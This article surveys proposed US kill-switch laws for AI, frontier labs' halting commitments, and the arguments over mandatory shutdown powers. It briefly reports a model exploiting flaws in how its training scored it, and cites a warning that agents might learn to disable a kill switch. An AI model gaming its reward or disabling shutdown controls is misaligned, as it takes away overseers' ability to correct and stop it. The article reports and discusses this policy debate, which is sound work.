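The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in September, is aimed at the organisations whose networks agents run on. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes standards that NIST would write for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them, and revoking their access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. For other organisations, the standards would be guidance. The bill addresses the inventory and identity problems that make agents hard to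 stop across several systems, but its sponsor's description does not give any official the power to order a halt.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a much broader bill. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal department that could order dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. Companies would need the department's approval before releasing advanced models. The bill is also in committee.

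In California, Newsom has moved closer to the idea he vetoed. On September 18, 2026, he ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch for advanced systems, The Indian Express reports. The order does not require any company to build a switch.

Democrats won majorities in Congress in the November elections, and some members of both parties support mandatory kill switches. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new majorities will press for rules on frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain while Republicans hold the White House.

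### What the laboratories have promised

Perez argued in October 2026 that the leading developers' safety frameworks make no provision for halting a model that is already running. The frameworks do contain other kinds of stop:

| Framework | What the company commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of three scenarios about its competitors |
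| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Withhold a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Halt further development at the "Critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards |

These commitments concern what to build or release next. They do not specify, for example, when Anthropic's staff should cut off a model that customers are already using.

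OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, comes closer. It counts the inability to shut down a model as a loss-of-control risk, and it provides for teams that investigate incidents and contain them if necessary. Containment could include a halt, but the incident procedure does not mention one or set a threshold for it. The framework also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Companies that sign the Code commit to withdrawing or recalling a model, as necessary, if they do not find its systemic risks acceptable, though each company makes that judgment itself. Perez's claim is therefore right about the three companies' own frameworks, but the Code contains a commitment about models already on the market.

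OpenAI's later documents further weaken Perez's criticism. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes permanent isolation for training the company's most capable models, and Control Room, announced the same month, can halt a running research job. OpenAI's August monitoring rule is closer to a promise, since it sets a time limit after which staff must pause suspicious activity. None of these measures is a public commitment on when OpenAI would halt a model that customers use, or on who outside the company could ask it to.

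Microsoft's general Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, covers versioning in more detail than the frontier frameworks do. Developers must describe a system's rollback plan, say which features staff can turn off, and state how long each change takes to reach every place the system runs. Perez observes that even this standard presupposes the ability to stop a system and does not require developers to build it.

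Companies have sometimes stopped more than their frameworks require. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had rolled back the training of Claude Mythos Preview in February, after finding that the model was exploiting flaws in how its training scored it. In April it froze some of the environments it used for reinforcement learning. It announced neither step at the time. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but continued to develop the model. These episodes suggest that developers will accept some delay, but outsiders may learn of a stop only months later, when they can no longer influence how the company restarts.

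### The dispute over mandates

Supporters of a mandate want every major developer to have a working switch and one authority to be clearly responsible for ordering its use. Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. There is some evidence that organisations do not prepare on their own. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. But the AI Kill Switch Act covers only the largest developers, so this survey of organisations in general better supports the local controls in the Stop Rogue AI Act.

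#### Distributed infrastructure

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is already in phones, laptops, networks and data centres, and that shutting it down would first require finding all of it. The Indian Express adds that large AI services run in many data centres with backup systems designed to keep them working.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would have each developer disable its own models, rather than create a universal switch. Developers can do this for hosted models, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users. Wilson's objection still holds for downloaded models and for anything an agent has already started elsewhere.

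#### Disruption

Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act would not require this, because its thresholds exclude all but the largest systems. But if the prescription software relied on one of those systems, it could still stop working when the system's developer obeyed a shutdown order. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that businesses' work could also halt overnight if officials used the power too aggressively or without clear standards.

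The bill would require the secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup. SB 1047 would likewise have required developers to consider the damage that a shutdown might do. These provisions should make a stop more selective, but they don't guarantee that a backup exists. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, says that organisations must plan for backups themselves, and that smaller companies are more exposed because they often depend on the same few models.

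Barlet also thinks clear rules on shutdowns could make companies more willing to invest, because uncertainty often discourages them from adopting AI more than regulation does.

#### Abuse of the power

A government that can shut down an AI service can also use that power to punish a company or favour its rivals. The Indian Express warns that hackers could also take over the switch. The bill's safeguards are proportionality, a report to Congress, and court review. Anadolu Agency stresses that Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers, so an official could not personally turn off a model.

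Companies would still face intense pressure to obey. The penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, so a company that ignored one for a week could owe $140 million, or 28% of the minimum revenue at which the bill applies. The secretary who issued the order would also be the first to review it.

Supporters of the bill can reply that the government already stops AI systems without a defined trigger or a route to court, as it did with its unpublished export-control order against Fable and Mythos. The bill would provide both, though it would not require the government to publish its orders.

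#### False security

A legal duty to have a switch may reassure people more than it should. The Indian Express points out that someone would need to monitor agents constantly to know when to use it, and that agents might learn to disable it. Guccione agrees that a kill switch alone would not make AI secure, but sees it as a minimum requirement for every frontier developer. He also argues that it would let organisations rely on controls they can verify rather than a vendor's assurances.

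The AI Kill Switch Act only partly supports that last argument. Homeland Security would have to verify a shutdown by audit, inspection or similar means, but only after a company reported carrying one out. The department could investigate earlier, but the bill does not require a rehearsal. The bill also exempts the non-public information that companies submit from disclosure laws, so their customers could not check it. A rule requiring regular drills and public reports of how long each stop took would answer the charge of false security much better.

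#### President Trump's preference for voluntary measures

President Trump has kept to voluntary measures. His executive order of June 2026 directs officials to design a scheme under which developers could give the government early access to powerful models. The section on the scheme states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. On September 29 he signed an accord with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord, which he called "morally binding", recommends internal controls and outside audits but does not address halting a system.

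Requiring companies to keep a kill switch is easier to reconcile with that position than requiring licenses, because companies could still release models without asking permission. The administration also hasn't left every decision to companies, since its Commerce Department issued the order against Fable and Mythos. According to the accord, its steps might one day become law, but they would have to be extended to cover shutdowns to do what the kill switch bills propose.
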